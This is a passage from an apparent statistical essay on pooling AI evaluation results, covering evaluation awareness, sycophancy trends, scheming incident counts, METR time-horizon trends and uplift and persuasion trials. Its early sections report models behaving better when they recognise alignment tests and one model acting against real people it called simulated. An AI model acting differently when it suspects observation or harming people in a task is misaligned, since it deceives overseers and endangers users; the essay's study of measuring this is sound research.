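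Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they can't confidently attribute the lower rates to better alignment. After reading transcripts from their reconstruction of the July incident, they also think awareness may partly explain why Opus 5.5 did better there than earlier Anthropic models. The gap between 2% and 45% shows that counting spontaneous remarks isn't enough, although the question may have prompted some models to think of alignment testing for the first time.

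We can use the mixture formula to estimate how much test awareness would be needed to explain the improvement. Suppose Opus 5 misbehaved at Mythos 5's rate of about 60% when it didn't recognise the test. To bring its measured rate down to 1%, it would have to recognise at least 98% of cases and never misbehave in them. If it recognised 80% and never misbehaved in those, a measured rate of 1% would imply a rate of 5% in the rest, which is five times the published figure but still far below 60%. So awareness alone can't account for the whole improvement unless recognition was nearly universal, though it could still make a model look several times safer than it is.

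Another kind of awareness can make a model look worse. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may take harmful actions because it thinks nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in less than 10%. Astra's misbehaviour rate of 32% may therefore be too high as an estimate of what it would do in a real environment, while Opus 5.5's 0% may be too low, so no single correction for awareness would work for both.

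A model's belief that its victims are simulated doesn't always excuse misbehaviour. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and acted against them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. This advice is sensible when deciding whether a model can be dangerous, but following it doesn't make the percentages comparable.

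### Evidence about trends

*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) reports that newer models do better on milder forms of misbehaviour. The study gave 18 models short passages with a blank and five options for filling it, ranging from no sign of a fault to a strong sign. Many of these scales concerned sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or defer to people. Across four major version changes, the newer model scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons (sign test, p = 0.00003).

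This test calculates how often at least 26 of 30 independent coin tosses would come up heads. But the 30 comparisons come from only four pairs of models, with 7 of 8, 8 of 8, 7 of 8 and 4 of 6 in favour of the newer one. A model that is generally less deferential will probably score lower on several sycophancy scales at once. If we count each pair as a single observation, all four favour the newer model, which would happen by chance one time in 16. That is suggestive, but much weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.00003.

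A sign test also counts a tiny improvement as much as a large one. Bosnjakovic reports that scores fell by 0.22, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 on four of the five-point scales between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5. The study ran each item once per model, so we don't know how much these scores would change on a second run. It also didn't establish that the scores predict behaviour elsewhere. Smaller updates showed no pattern, and scores fell in 12 of 22 comparisons.

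Some of the drop may come from models that are better at working out what a test measures, though the evidence on this is also mixed. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied prefill awareness, a related ability to recognise text that researchers have written into a model's earlier output. Researchers insert such text to see, for example, whether the model will continue misconduct it appears to have begun. In one misconduct test, Claude Opus 4.5 said in 88% of cases that the earlier messages weren't its own. There were no genuine examples of its misconduct for comparison, so we don't know how often it would wrongly disown those.

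Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same conversations, some with one reply replaced by text from another source. The score is the chance that a model rates a replaced reply as more suspicious than an original one, so guessing gives 0.50. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.52 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 0.80 for Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (0.66) scored well above GPT-4o (0.43). However, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.59) scored lower than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.66). Size may matter as well, since Llama 3.1 scored 0.58 with 70 billion parameters and 0.51 with 8 billion. Fourteen models from five developers are too few to separate the effects of release date, size and developer. When simply told to continue the conversation, every model, including the best detectors, mentioned tampering less than 1% of the time.

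Reports from real use avoid many of the problems of artificial tests. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched posts on X for screenshots and shared conversations that appeared to show scheming or related behaviour. They used a language model to score the evidence and identified 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly count rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last.

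A count without a denominator isn't a rate. The number of incidents found is roughly

$$N = U \times r \times v$$

where $U$ is the amount of use, $r$ is the rate of misbehaviour, and $v$ is the chance that an incident ends up in the data. If use tripled and people became 1.6 times as likely to post good evidence, the count would rise 4.8-fold with no change in the models' behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues themselves name greater use of AI agents and changes in reporting as possible causes.

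Posts about scheming grew only 1.7-fold, so incidents per post nearly tripled. A general rise in discussion is therefore less likely to explain the increase in incidents. But the number of posts measures how much people talk about scheming, not how many tasks they give to agents. The incident count is also sensitive to the threshold, since 516 of the 698 incidents had the lowest qualifying score. The data are good evidence that such behaviour occurs outside laboratories, but they can't show whether a typical task has become riskier.

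### What can be pooled?

Differences between two conditions for the same model are the best candidates for pooling. Researchers run one snapshot through the same scenarios twice, changing one thing between runs, and use the log odds ratio between the two conditions as the effect size. An analyst can pool these effect sizes across models if the studies made the same change in similar scenarios.

Such differences are less sensitive to evaluation awareness than the rates themselves. Suppose a new instruction halves misbehaviour both when a model recognises the test and when it doesn't. In the earlier example, the measured rate falls from 25% to 12.5% for the older model and from 10% to 5% for the newer one. The reductions in percentage points differ, but the log odds ratios are −0.85 and −0.75, which are close enough to pool.

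This works only if the instruction doesn't change recognition. Suppose it doesn't change how the older model behaves in either recognised or unrecognised cases, but makes the model recognise 80% of cases instead of 20%. The rate then falls from 25% to 10%, and the instruction appears to work very well. The OpenAI and Apollo experiment suggests that training against scheming might also increase recognition. Researchers should report signs of awareness with and without the instruction, and ideally test a version in which they suppress those signs.

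The choice of scale matters when the behaviour is rare. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest dividing the evaluation differential by the standard deviation of the scores to make different behaviours comparable. On that scale, a rise from 5% in tests to 25% in real use is 0.58, while a rise from 0.1% to 1% is only 0.12, even though it is a tenfold increase. In log odds, the two rises are 1.8 and 2.3, so the second is larger. The log-odds scale is therefore better for rare but serious misconduct.

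Wang and colleagues give a real example of a difference within models, although it concerns harmless preferences rather than misconduct. They asked eight models everyday questions, such as whether they prefer indie games or blockbusters, and kept the questions that each model answered consistently. They then inserted text into the model's answer that argued either for or against its usual choice, and recorded whether the model contradicted the text. Because each model had a different set of questions, Wang and colleagues warn against comparing the raw rates between models. The difference between the two conditions is less affected by this problem, because each model serves as its own control.

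All eight models contradicted the text more often when it argued against their usual choice, with odds ratios from 6.5 to 32.4. An equally weighted average on the log scale gives an odds ratio of about 12. If we treat all of the scatter as true variation, the prediction interval runs from about 3 to 47. This interval is wide, but unlike the one for AISI's raw rates, it lets us predict the direction of the effect in a new model.

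The interval understates the uncertainty about the size of the effect. Three of the eight models are Claude models from the same generation, and models from one family aren't independent evidence. Among these three, the odds ratio rose with model size, from 6.5 for Haiku to 16.8 for Sonnet and 32.4 for Opus. Someone who knows the size of the next Claude model could therefore guess its odds ratio more accurately than by using the average, 12.

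## Does meta-regression on scale or release date help?

Meta-regression turns a guess of this kind into an estimate with a standard error. For the five tutors, the moderator $x_i$ can be the generation number, from 1 to 5. All the studies have the same weight, so the slope and its standard error are

$$\hat\beta_1 = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2} = \frac{1.0}{10} = 0.10, \qquad SE(\hat\beta_1) = \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{10}} = 0.016$$

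The effect rises by 0.10 per generation. The line passes through all five results, so the estimate of $\tau^2$ falls from 0.0225 to zero. For the sixth generation, the line gives a forecast of 0.60 with a standard error of

$$0.05\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}+\frac{(6-3)^2}{10}} = 0.052$$

and a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.70, far narrower than the prediction interval that ignored the order of the models (−0.23 to 0.83).

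The formula assumes that the sixth effect will lie on the line. It also leaves out why the effects rose, which matters whenever the studies differ in anything besides the model.

### A slope of 0.12 from a model that makes no difference

Suppose every version of another tutor works equally well, but pupils gain more in a laboratory, where a researcher keeps them on task, than in a classroom. Two classroom studies test generations 1 and 2, and two laboratory studies test generations 3 and 4. Each study has a standard error of 0.05.

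| Generation | Setting | Result | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Field | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 2 | Field | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 3 | Laboratory | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 4 | Laboratory | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The fitted slope is 0.12 per generation, with a standard error of 0.022. A random-effects regression raises the standard error to 0.042, but the slope is still almost three times its standard error. A school that used the line to forecast the effect of generation 5 would expect 0.55, but its pupils would gain 0.10.

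The general formula for this error is

$$E(\hat\beta_1) = \beta_1 + \gamma d$$

where $\beta_1$ is the true change per generation, $\gamma$ is the difference between the settings, and $d$ is the slope we get by regressing the setting (0 for field, 1 for laboratory) on generation. Here $\beta_1$ is zero, $\gamma$ is 0.30 and $d$ is 0.4, which gives 0.12. Testing more pupils would shrink the standard error and leave the 0.12 where it is.

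Confounding can also hide a real improvement. If the tutor gained 0.15 with each generation and the laboratory studies came first, $d$ would be −0.4 and the slope would be only 0.03. The programming studies that Maier and colleagues pooled also shifted over time from the laboratory to companies and open-source projects.

Even if all four studies were perfect randomised trials, the slope would still mislead. Thompson and Higgins (2002), in *How should meta‐regression analyses be undertaken and interpreted?*, treat relations between studies as observational because randomisation applies only within each study. It makes the pupils with the tutor comparable to the pupils without it, but nobody randomly assigned model generations to settings. Cochrane's handbook gives an example from leukaemia treatment, where bone marrow transplants may appear to work better when the sibling who donates is younger.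 The benefit probably depends on the patient's own age, which tends to be close to the sibling's. A model's release date could easily appear to matter in the same way, when the effect actually depends on the setting.

Adding the setting to the regression lowers the slope to exactly zero, its true value, but raises the standard error from 0.022 to 0.05. The 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.10 per generation, so these four studies can't rule out that the tutor is improving as fast as the one in the first example.

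### Date and compute rise together

The standard error rose because generation and setting are correlated ($r$ = 0.89), so there is little information about either one with the other held constant. When a regression contains two covariates with correlation $r$, the standard error of each coefficient grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

compared with uncorrelated covariates and the same residual scatter. Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, has grown over the years, so it is correlated with release date. At a correlation of 0.9 the factor is 2.3, and an analyst would need about five times as many studies to make up for it. At 0.99 the factor is 7.

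The correlation between release date and compute is a bigger problem for explaining results than for forecasting them. If the two keep rising together, an analyst can use either and get similar forecasts. The choice matters when the question is what would happen if compute stopped growing, or when a developer releases a small model that is as good as last year's large one.

Including both small recent models and large old ones is the best way to separate the effects of size and release date, because it lowers the correlation between them. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) included both variables in one regression to predict the distance between a model's choices in moral dilemmas and people's. The distance shrank as models grew, with an exponent of 0.12, so a model ten times as large was about 24% closer. Adding release date did not improve the fit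 (p = 0.76), and the residuals after accounting for size had almost no correlation with date (0.05).

Adding an indicator for reasoning ability did improve it (p = 0.007). So one specific change in how developers build models mattered, even though date, a proxy for all such changes, did not. I would be wary of applying this result to misbehaviour or uplift, where safeguards and users also change over time.

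### What each covariate stands for

| Covariate | What it stands for | Availability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | Everything that changed over time, including training, safeguards, tests and users | Known for nearly every identified model | Can't separate one cause from another |
| Parameters | The size of the neural network | Mostly open models | Ignores the training data and later tuning |
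| Training compute | The amount of calculation in training | Often undisclosed for closed models | Ignores safeguards and the effort a model spends on each answer |
| Capability index | What a model can do on a set of tests | Only for models that someone has tested | Depends on the tests and the harness |

How much a covariate explains also depends on the outcome. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), the logarithm of model size explained 81% of the variance in how many facts models had memorised but only about 50% of the variance in their linguistic competence. The slope for facts was about twice as steep (0.059 versus 0.029). An adjustment for size that works for one outcome can therefore be badly wrong for another, even with the same models.

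Training compute seems to be the most principled measure of scale, but it is usually missing for the models people most want to know about. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the records of 62 AI systems and found that compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed 2026 release in the sample. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a result on METR's widely used measure of task length.

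An analyst who drops the studies without compute figures keeps only open models and older closed ones, and has to extrapolate to newer closed models. Predicting the missing compute figures from release date doesn't help either, because the predictions add no information beyond the dates themselves. Outside estimates of compute are better, provided that the analysis accounts for their error.

A capability index, which combines a model's scores on several tests, is closer to what affects most outcomes. But a forecaster doesn't yet know the next model's capability. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) therefore predicts capability from release date, and then the outcome from capability. Of six methods tested on 38 past models, the best was a version of this approach that measured capability with a component extracted from benchmark scores. A version that used Elo ratings,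 which come from people's choices between two models' answers, was close behind.

Those outcomes were benchmark scores, which an index of benchmark scores should predict well. The index predicts jailbreak success less well, as the unusually robust early Llama models showed. Including both capability and date can then be informative, because the coefficient for date shows whether later models differ from earlier ones of the same capability. For attack success, an outdated attacker may also produce such a difference.

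### Twelve effects on persuasion

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared AI models with human persuaders, using 12 effect estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, and $I^2$ was 76%.

They then tested model, topic and format (a single message or a conversation) as moderators, and none was significant by itself. GPT-3 models scored 0.06 lower than GPT-4 (interval −0.25 to 0.12). When all three moderators went into one regression, however, several coefficients became significant, and GPT-3 scored 0.22 higher than GPT-4 (interval 0.02 to 0.42).

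The studies' designs explain why this number is so fragile. Here are the 12 effects by model and format:

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 2 health, 2 politics, 1 other | None |
| GPT-4 | 2 health | 2 politics |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | None | 2 politics, 1 other |

GPT-3 and GPT-4 were tested in the same format and on the same topic only in single messages about health, so the adjusted difference of 0.22 comes entirely from the four effects in that category, which belong to two papers. One paper had people rate how effective short GPT-3 messages about vaccination seemed, while the other measured how longer GPT-4 stories affected people's support for policies and their intentions. Because the papers used different outcome measures, among other differences, the coefficient does not isolate a decline in persuasion between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

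The intercept has a similar problem. It implies that GPT-4 would be 0.44 standard deviations more persuasive than a human in a conversation about health, a combination none of the studies tested. For the combinations they did test, the regression's predictions range from −0.10 to 0.22.

Hölbling and colleagues warn that their combined model, which explains 82% of the between-study variance, may be overfitted. In their cumulative meta-analysis, a slight human advantage shrank towards zero as they added newer studies. They think this trend may reflect how researchers used the models rather than the models themselves, because newer studies more often allowed a conversation. I think they are right. All five GPT-3 effects come from single messages and all three Claude effects from conversations, so the data can hardly separate the two explanations.

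### How many studies are enough?

According to Cochrane's handbook, a meta-regression needs at least ten studies for each characteristic it includes, and even ten are too few when the characteristic is unevenly distributed. The combined persuasion model has seven studies and five coefficients besides the intercept. Of 81 medical meta-analyses from 2002 and 2012 that used meta-regression, 14 (17%) had fewer than five studies per covariate (Geissbühler, Hincapié and colleagues, 2021, *Most published meta-regression analyses based on aggregate data suffer from methodological pitfalls*).

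A more common problem, in 53 of the 81, was a covariate that averages over a study's participants, such as their mean age. A relation between such averages may be absent or reversed among individuals. Release date has this problem if participants chose among several models, as in the biology trial, and the analyst enters an average date, but not if everyone in a study used the same model.

Higgins and Thompson also showed in 2004 that standard meta-regression produces many false positives when there are few studies, many covariates and real heterogeneity. They recommend a permutation test before claiming a relationship. The analyst shuffles the covariate among the studies, refits the line each time, and counts how often the slope is at least as steep as the original.

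In the example with two settings, the common-effect regression put the slope more than five standard errors from zero, but the permutation p-value is 0.33. Two results of 0.10 and two of 0.40 can be arranged over four generations in six ways, and two of the six give a slope of 0.12 or −0.12. For the five tutors, 2 of the 120 possible orders give a slope as steep as 0.10 in either direction, so the p-value is 0.017.

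The test protects against chance findings but not confounding. If ten field studies tested early generations and ten laboratory studies tested later ones, the p-value would be tiny even though the slope came from the difference in setting.

### Better answers to dental questions

The case for a trend is stronger when the outcome doesn't depend on people's behaviour. Doubleday, Cheverko and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal trends in large language model (LLM) accuracy*, pooled 27 articles in which AI models answered multiple-choice dentistry questions. Accuracy rose over time (p < 0.001). Neither the type of question nor its source had a significant effect, so easier questions are a less likely explanation for the rise.

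However, heterogeneity ($I^2$) remained at 90% or more across the models. Suppose a typical study asks 200 questions and the model answers 70% correctly. The sampling error is then about 3.2 percentage points. If $I^2$ is 90%, $\tau^2$ is nine times the sampling variance, so true accuracy varies between studies with a standard deviation of almost 10 points. Even with a significant slope, a forecast for any particular exam could be wrong by 20 points.

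*Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions* pooled 39 studies across model versions without accounting for time, and found an overall accuracy of 63.7%, with an $I^2$ of 91.5%. The paper concludes that the models are currently insufficient for making clinical decisions on their own. That may well be true, but ChatGPT-4, the model tested most often, had already reached about 73%, and it is now old. The paper's better evidence of progress comes from studies that gave several versions the same questions, so differences between question sets can't explain why ChatGPT-4 did significantly better than its predecessors.

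Doubleday and colleagues also found that OpenAI's models did better than their competitors. If later studies tested a larger share of competitors, a regression on date would understate the progress within each family. A developer that releases many models can also distort the slope. To address unequal numbers, *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) divided models into release periods, drew one model per family in each period, fitted the regression, and repeated this 1,000 times. If the slopes hardly vary, the trend doesn't depend on which model represents its family. The procedure can't remove the effect of a change that all families shared, such as a new way of prompting.

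The choice of date also matters. Reviewers often have only the publication date, which equals the model's release date plus a delay. If the delay has nothing to do with the effect or with the release date, the expected slope shrinks by a factor of

$$\frac{\text{var(release)}}{\text{var(release)}+\text{var(delay)}}$$

Using publication date in place of release date shrinks the estimated trend by a fifth if release dates have a standard deviation of one year and publication delays have one of half a year. A worse problem is that newer publications also have newer methods. Cochrane's handbook says that a relation between effect and publication year is seldom informative, and warns that finding one tempts researchers to search through everything else that changed. The remedy is to record the release date of the model snapshot. If a paper names only "ChatGPT", the dates of the experiment at least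 narrow down which snapshot it used.

### Ceilings and reversals

A straight line can rise past the upper limit that most outcomes have. If three generations answer 40%, 60% and 80% of questions correctly, a line through the percentages predicts 100% for the fourth and 120% for the fifth. A line through the log odds avoids impossible forecasts, giving about 90% and 96%. But it can still predict scores that are too high if the answer key is wrong for a tenth of the questions, since even a perfect model would then score about 90%, and scores would level off there while the models kept improving.

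Reversals are harder to notice. Attack success rates over five generations could be 10%, 30%, 50%, 30% and 10% if models first became competent enough to follow complicated attacks and then learned to refuse them. A straight line fitted to these rates has a slope of zero, so a table of moderators would list release date as not significant. The pattern is obvious in a plot. A curved term in the regression can describe it, but it adds one more coefficient to estimate from the same few studies.

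### Three doubling times from one data set

METR's time-horizon trend is probably the best-known regression on release date in AI research. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks mainly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, so the slope gives a doubling time. METR (2026) revised the set of tasks in January 2026 and published the following fits.

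| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The highest horizon in that update was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. From there, the three slopes imply horizons of about 19, 37 and 93 hours for the best model a year later, and the regression gives no basis for choosing between the windows. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. All three forecasts exceed that limit, so the tasks behind the trend couldn't show which was right.

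The slope gets steeper in later windows with both sets of tasks, so the revision can't fully explain this. But the revision did change the trend since 2023. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Pooling old and new measurements with a moderator for the task set would wrongly shift every model by the same amount. The match between 196 and 197 days is also limited evidence that the two task sets agree, because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and used their old estimates in both fits.

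The newest models strongly influence the forecast, and near the ceiling they are also the hardest to measure. In the example with five tutors, an error of 0.10 in the middle study moves the forecast for generation 6 by 0.02, but the same error in the newest study moves it by 0.08. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In March 2026, METR showed that leaving out the tasks it had made public, about 15% of the total, cut this estimate to about 7 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact.

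METR also found a mistake in its statistical model that month. Correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less, so the error had made the trend too steep. But a cut of 20% is only about a third of a doubling, and the models since 2024 span several doublings. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* gives METR's fitted doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days in data up to April 2026, almost the same as January's 131. In this case the choice of window affects the estimated doubling time far more than the correction does.

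### Past the newest model

A different measure has since given some support to the steeper recent slope. METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the findings. On Anthropic's index of benchmark results, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Extending the earlier line in October 2025 would have predicted only about half of the following year's progress.

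METR adds that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. It also notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify. Before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check much of it.

The estimate also depends on which models are in the regression. It was 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document and rose to 1.9 when METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone were compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. A jump and a new slope lead to different forecasts, but one result after the change can't distinguish between them. If the sixth tutor has an effect of 0.70 instead of 0.60, a single jump implies 0.80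 for the seventh, and a doubled slope implies 0.90.

Even a correct forecast applies only to the outcome in the regression. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI for real research. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI completed inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier than benchmark tasks. The OpenAI data cover only five months at one company, and Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic because it has released less detail. But this is the right kind of check, and a ministry could do the same by measuring the newest tutor in ordinary classrooms before relying on a trend fitted to laboratory results.

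## What do experiments that test many models at once add?

The ministry could test only the newest tutor in classrooms, but that would only add one more separate study to the collection. It could instead recruit 600 pupils, randomly assign each to one of the five generations or to no tutor, and give everyone the same lessons and exam in the same month.

Testing every version in a single trial removes the differences between studies. The tutor that never improved appeared to gain 0.12 per generation only because researchers tested its later versions in a laboratory. In a single trial, every version has the same setting and exam, and the pupils in each group differ only by chance. Comparing generation 5 with generation 2 then estimates how much similar pupils would gain if their school replaced the older tutor with the newer one.

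The comparison doesn't show why the newer tutor is better. The ministry randomizes which model each pupil uses, but not the models' release dates or training compute. A later model may also have had different post-training, when a developer tunes a trained model to follow instructions and behave in a certain way. A slope across the models in a trial is therefore still observational, like a meta-regression slope, although it has fewer rival explanations.

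### The number of models limits the slope

Let $x_j$ be the release date (or the logarithm of the training compute) of model $j$. The result of person $i$ with that model is

$$y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta x_j + u_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $u_j$ is everything else that makes model $j$ better or worse than its date would suggest, with variance $\tau^2$, and $e_{ij}$ is variation between people, with variance $\sigma^2$. If $N$ people are divided equally among $J$ models, the variance of the estimated slope is

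$$\text{var}(\hat\beta) = \frac{1}{\text{var}(x)}\left(\frac{\tau^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right)$$

Adding people shrinks only the second term in the brackets. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1, $\tau$ is 0.1, and 500 people use five models. The sum in the brackets is then 0.002 + 0.002 = 0.004. Doubling the number of people lowers it to 0.003. Spreading the original 500 people over 25 models with the same range of dates lowers it to 0.0024.

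An analysis that treats all participants as independent leaves out the first term. In the example with five models, it would give half the true variance, so the standard error would be 29% too small.

### Thirteen models and 500 professionals

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through the online platform Prolific. A screening survey turned away about 90% of applicants. Merali randomly assigned each participant to one of 13 models or to a control group without AI. Each participant then did a task from their own profession, such as revising a report or analysing an experiment, which took 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work, or $30 if an expert rated it at least 5 out of 7.

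Each later year of release was associated with about 8% less time per task (95% confidence interval 0.5% to 15% less, p ≈ 0.04). Each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 6% less time (95% confidence interval 16% less to 6% more, p ≈ 0.31). Merali's standard errors for compute allow for unequal variances but treat participants as independent. With about 24 people per model, the true standard errors would be 40% larger if the standard deviation between models, for reasons other than compute or release date, were a fifth of that between people. That would raise a p-value of 0.04 to about 0.14.

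Merali then divides the yearly gain into a part due to compute and a part due to better algorithms. Training compute grew about sixfold a year, so on the logarithmic scale its contribution is

$$\log_{10}(6.2) \times 0.0608 = 0.048$$

out of a total of 0.083. The remaining 0.035 is attributed to algorithms. The headline split is 56% compute and 44% algorithms, although these figures actually give 58% and 42%, which is also what the paper's discussion reports. The difference hardly matters given the uncertainty. Even if we treat the total as known exactly, the interval for the share due to compute runs from about −50% to 170%.

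### How the control group enters the slope

The two slopes also come from different samples. The compute regression includes only the 316 participants who used AI. The date regression adds about 160 people from the control group and assigns them a release date of month zero, November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The date slope therefore mixes the difference between newer and older models with the difference between using any AI and using none.

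To see how much this can matter, suppose the 13 models came out two months apart, from 6 to 30 months after ChatGPT, and a third of the participants are in the control group. If AI changes an outcome by $\Delta$ whichever model people use, the expected slope is

$$\Delta \times \frac{\tfrac{1}{3} \times 18}{56 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 18^2} = 0.037\,\Delta \text{ per month}$$

where 18 is the average release month of the models and 56 is its variance. The slope isn't zero, even though newer models are no better than older ones. The next table compares this prediction with three of Merali's results.

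| Outcome | Effect of any AI | Monthly slope expected if all models are equal | Monthly slope reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base earnings per minute (dollars) | 0.56 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| Earnings per minute with bonuses (dollars) | 1.06 | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| Grade on non-agentic tasks (out of 7) | 0.82 | 0.030 | 0.032 |

The release dates in this calculation are invented, but other plausible dates change the expected slopes by only about a tenth. The reported slopes are therefore about what we would see if all 13 models were equally helpful. This doesn't prove that the models are equal, because the same slopes could include a real improvement. A regression on release date using only AI users would be a better test.

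The check is less direct for task time. The appendix gives the average saving with AI as 143 seconds out of about 1,600, or 9% (standard error 116 seconds). The date slope would be about 4% a year, half the reported figure, if every model saved 9%, and slightly over 8% if every model saved 18%. The typical saving may well be larger than 9%, because average base earnings per minute rose by 81%, though that average gives a lot of weight to people who finish very quickly.

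This also undermines the 44% credited to algorithms. A constant 9% saving would add about 0.041 a year to the date slope, more than the remainder of 0.035. Merali's "algorithmic progress" could simply be the difference between having AI and not having it.

Merali's forecast that AI will raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade depends on the same slope. It starts from the 81% gain, assumes task times fall by 8% a year for five years, and multiplies the result by the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%) and labour's share of costs (57%). Without the yearly improvement, the formula gives 9%. Sampling error in the slope alone could put the forecast anywhere between 10% and 35%.

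The trial also appeared to show faster progress on non-agentic tasks, such as writing and analysis, than on agentic ones, which required several steps with outside tools. Time fell by 10.7% per year of model release on non-agentic tasks and by 4.8% on agentic ones. The gap shrank when Merali added participants' background characteristics to the regressions, with figures of 10.5% and 9.6%. Participants had only a text-based chatbot with little access to tools, so the results are weak evidence about today's agents.

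### Better answers from the model, but not from its users

Merali also gave the non-agentic tasks to 11 of the models without a person involved, and had experts grade the output. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the grade by 0.51 points, and the best models averaged over 6 out of 7. People without AI averaged 3.5. People with AI averaged about 4.3, and their grades hardly changed with compute (slope −0.03, interval −0.33 to 0.27).

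The interval excludes 0.51, so the two slopes probably differ, though this calculation again ignores differences between models that have nothing to do with compute. Merali concludes that people improved weak drafts and made strong ones worse. Another possible explanation is that the payment rules gave participants little reason to polish their work or spend time getting the best answer out of the model, since a grade of 7 earned no more than a grade of 5. Either way, a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores could be badly wrong, because a model's own output can improve a lot without much effect on its users' work.

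An earlier trial found a clearer effect of compute. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, a paper with the same main title, tested 13 models with 300 professional translators. Each translated one text without help, then five more short texts with an assigned model or, in the control group, alone. A tenfold increase in compute went with 12.3% less time and with grades 0.25 points (0.18 standard deviations) higher. Time fell by 21.1% for translators who had been slow on the first text but only 4.9% for the fast ones, so the effect of compute also depends on who takes part.

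The figure of 12.3% comes from dividing a slope of 51 seconds by the average time with AI. The regression on log time, which is the scale of the later trial, gives about 9%. On this scale, the two trials agree reasonably well:

| Trial | Change in log time per tenfold compute | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | −0.093 | 0.036 | 73% |
| Consultants, analysts and managers | −0.061 | 0.059 | 27% |
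| Combined | −0.084 | 0.031 | |

The combined estimate is a reduction of about 8% for each tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from 2% to 14%. The interval is too narrow, because results from people who used the same model aren't independent, and neither are five translations by the same person. Slopes are still better suited to pooling than average gains, because each slope compares models within one trial. If the relation with log compute is a straight line, the slope doesn't depend on whether a trial used old or new models.

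Measured quality rose with compute for the translators but stayed flat for the other professions in the later trial. That trial may have been too small to detect the same improvement, since its interval for non-agentic tasks extends to 0.27, just above the translators' 0.25.

### Persuasion and the effect of post-training

Persuasion experiments can have many more participants, because each person needs only a few minutes. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write 720 messages on ten US political issues. They then asked 25,982 Americans how much they agreed with a position. Some had read a message from a model or a human, and the control group had read none. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

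A meta-regression on the natural logarithm of the number of parameters gave a slope of 1.26 points, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.87. This equals 2.9 points (1.5 to 4.3) per tenfold increase in parameters.

The regression also estimates how much effects vary for reasons other than model size. The standard deviation was 3.4 points between messages, 2.3 between issues and 1.0 between models. If a study used only one message per model, the differences it found between models would therefore mostly reflect which messages were sampled. With 30 messages per model, as here, the variation between messages contributes only about 0.6 points to a model's average.

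The slope itself varied between issues, with a standard deviation of 0.87. Treating the ten issues as a sample gives a prediction interval for the slope on a new issue of

$$1.26 \pm 2.26\sqrt{0.87^2 + 0.31^2} = 1.26 \pm 2.09$$

or about −0.8 to 3.4. Size clearly helps on average across these issues, but it might not help on the next one.

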